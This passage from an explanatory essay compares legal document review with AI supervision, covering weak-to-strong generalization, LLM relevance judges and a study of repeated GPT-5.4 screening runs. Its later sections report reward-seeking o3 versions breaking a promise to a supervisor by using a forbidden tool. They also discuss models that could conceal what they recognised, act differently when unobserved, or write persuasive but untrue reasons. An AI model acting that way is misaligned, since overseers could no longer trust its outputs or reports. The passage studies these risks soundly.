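| Teacher | 43.1% | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 65.1% | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on unfiltered teacher labels | 69.3% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on filtered teacher labels | 73.7% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Trained on correct labels | 73.8% | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Filtering worked nearly as well as using correct labels. But the network needed correct labels from another set of questions to learn which answers to trust, and it became less reliable when the task changed form, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

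The table also shows that a student can outperform its teacher without having improved much through training. By Burns and colleagues' formula, OLMo2-13B recovered 83% of the gap after training on unfiltered labels, but it would have scored 81% before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the untrained student's score, which gives a recovery of 12%.

Other recent work is theoretical. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that, for certain idealised networks, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so a tenfold drop in the teacher's error can bring a hundredfold drop in the student's. It also identifies conditions in which the student doesn't improve on the teacher. In a related setting, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization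 in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that a student can learn at the best possible rate even when more data no longer improves its teacher. Neither result establishes how inaccurate a particular law firm's reviewers could be before the software's performance declined.

Two papers from 2025 give reasons for more caution. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* finds that existing techniques, including using the strong model to improve the weak labels, still fall well short of what is possible. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports that weak models vary more in quality on data unlike their training data. Its method combines several weak models and learns how to weight them while training the strong model. The method usually gave the most weight to the best weak model, without any information about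 which one was best. This result is consistent with Li and Cai's proof, but the proof does mean that no such method can be guaranteed to work without clean labels.

### Language models as judges

Language models can also supply the labels used to score a system, at lower cost than human assessors and for far more documents. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) opposes this use. It points out that a query poorly represents what a person wants, so every search system can only estimate which documents are relevant. A language model that judges relevance is also making an estimate, so its labels are in effect the output of another search system.

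Using a machine judge's labels as the gold standard becomes circular when the judge resembles the system it scores. Suppose a collection has 100 responsive documents, and a language model acting as the judge marks 80 of them as responsive, along with 20 that are not. An identical model would score 100% recall and 100% precision. A better system finds 95 of the responsive documents, including the judge's 80, and wrongly marks five that the judge rejected. Its precision is only 80%, because its 15 additional finds count as mistakes along with its five real ones. Its recall is also only 80%, because it leaves out the 20 documents that the judge wrongly marked.

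Language models can still be useful for evaluation. If a model's errors don't favour any of the systems it compares, it may still rank them correctly, as Voorhees found with human assessors. People can also correct its estimates. Say a model labels a discard pile of 10,000 documents and marks 300, or 3%, as responsive. An expert reads a random sample of 500 from the pile and finds ten responsive documents, while the model marked 15 in the same sample. The model's rate was one percentage point too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the pile is 2%, or 200 documents. The more closely the model agrees with the expert, the more precise this estimate is.

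Human labels can also become circular if researchers keep designing systems against the same labels. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* raises this concern about the 2019 TREC collection and reports 32 citations of the collection at two conferences in 2024.

### Asking the same model twice

If errors are scattered, a second opinion should catch many of them. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) provide data on this from a task much like document review. They were choosing studies for a review of research on the social meaning of gaze, and they published their plan for comparing human and LLM screening before screening began.

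One researcher, a team of four trained students and several language models each screened the same 1,131 titles and abstracts. The researcher, the student team and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found between 82.3% and 82.9% of the 316 studies later confirmed as eligible, and kept 42% to 45% of the records for full reading. The researcher spent almost 20 hours screening, while each GPT-5.4 run needed an estimated 12 to 24 minutes of human attention.

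The two GPT-5.4 runs used the same instructions and files of about 100 records each. They disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. Even so, they mostly missed the same studies. The last column shows how many studies both would have missed if their errors had been unrelated:

| Pair | Missed by the first | Missed by the second | Missed by both | Expected if unrelated |
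|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and student team | 54 | 56 | 6 | 10 |
| Researcher and GPT-5.4 | 54 | 55 | 9 | 9 |
| Student team and GPT-5.4 | 56 | 55 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 and its repeat run | 55 | 54 | 40 | 9 |

Running the model again raised recall only to 87%, whereas the researcher's screening reached 98% when combined with the students' and 97% when combined with GPT-5.4's. A second judge helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first, so rerunning the same model is a poor choice.

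When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all 1,131 records at once, the share of eligible studies it found dropped to 67%. They did this in only one run, so the comparison can't prove that the file size caused the drop.

All these recall figures are probably too high. A study could count as eligible only if the researcher, the student team, the first GPT-5.4 run or a run of Google's Gemini 3 had kept it for full reading, and nobody read the 209 records that all four rejected. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of those, two of which deserved a full reading. Restricting the list of eligible studies in this way especially inflates the recall of the pair of human screeners, because a study that both had missed could enter the list only if one of the two models had kept it. The researcher who screened alone also made the final eligibility decisions, which may have favoured that person's own screening.

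### Where the comparison with AI supervision stops

In legal review, a senior lawyer can read any document, and that lawyer's interpretation of the request counts as correct for the review, so the team can get correct labels for a random sample. Researchers who study weak-to-strong generalization also have correct labels, which they use to calculate the strong model's ceiling performance. But people who supervise a system more capable than themselves may have no one who can reliably tell them whether its answer is right.

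A classifier that counts words also cannot take into account who is judging it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that a grader scores highly, can teach a language model to do so. In July 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al.) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, which taught one copy that its grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught the other the reverse.

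Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a task it could not finish without that tool. Early in o3's training, the copy that believed its grader rewarded finished tasks broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy broke it 24% of the time. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to choose what its grader rewards over what its developers want, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The versions tested had received no safety training, so the result does not show how the released o3 behaves.

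A simple classifier trained on Reviewer B's labels rejects the Heron emails because nothing in its training suggests that they are responsive. A model optimised for its grader's approval might identify the emails as being about price and still reject them, because it predicts that B will approve. Both would make the same systematic error, but the second model's labels would conceal that it had identified what the emails were about.

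Random sampling still works on a finished batch of labels, because the model labelled every document before anyone chose the sample. The sample can't show how the model will behave later, when its input suggests that nobody is checking. The model's reasons can also mislead checkers who read them. The expert in the Redgrave study read the model's reasons before changing ten decisions. A model trained to win approval could learn to write reasons that persuade people whether or not the reasons are true.

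Finally, recall and precision apply to yes-or-no labels. Cameron notes that lawyers' classification software can also write summaries and chronologies, which lawyers already use in live cases, and that no answer key exists for these. Some of this work can still be checked. If 19 of a chronology's 20 entries match the documents they cite, 95% of its entries are accurate, which resembles precision. Measuring recall would require a complete list of the events that belonged in the chronology, and two competent lawyers would probably write different lists. A summary or a legal argument is even harder to check, because every sentence in it can be accurate while the whole is misleading.
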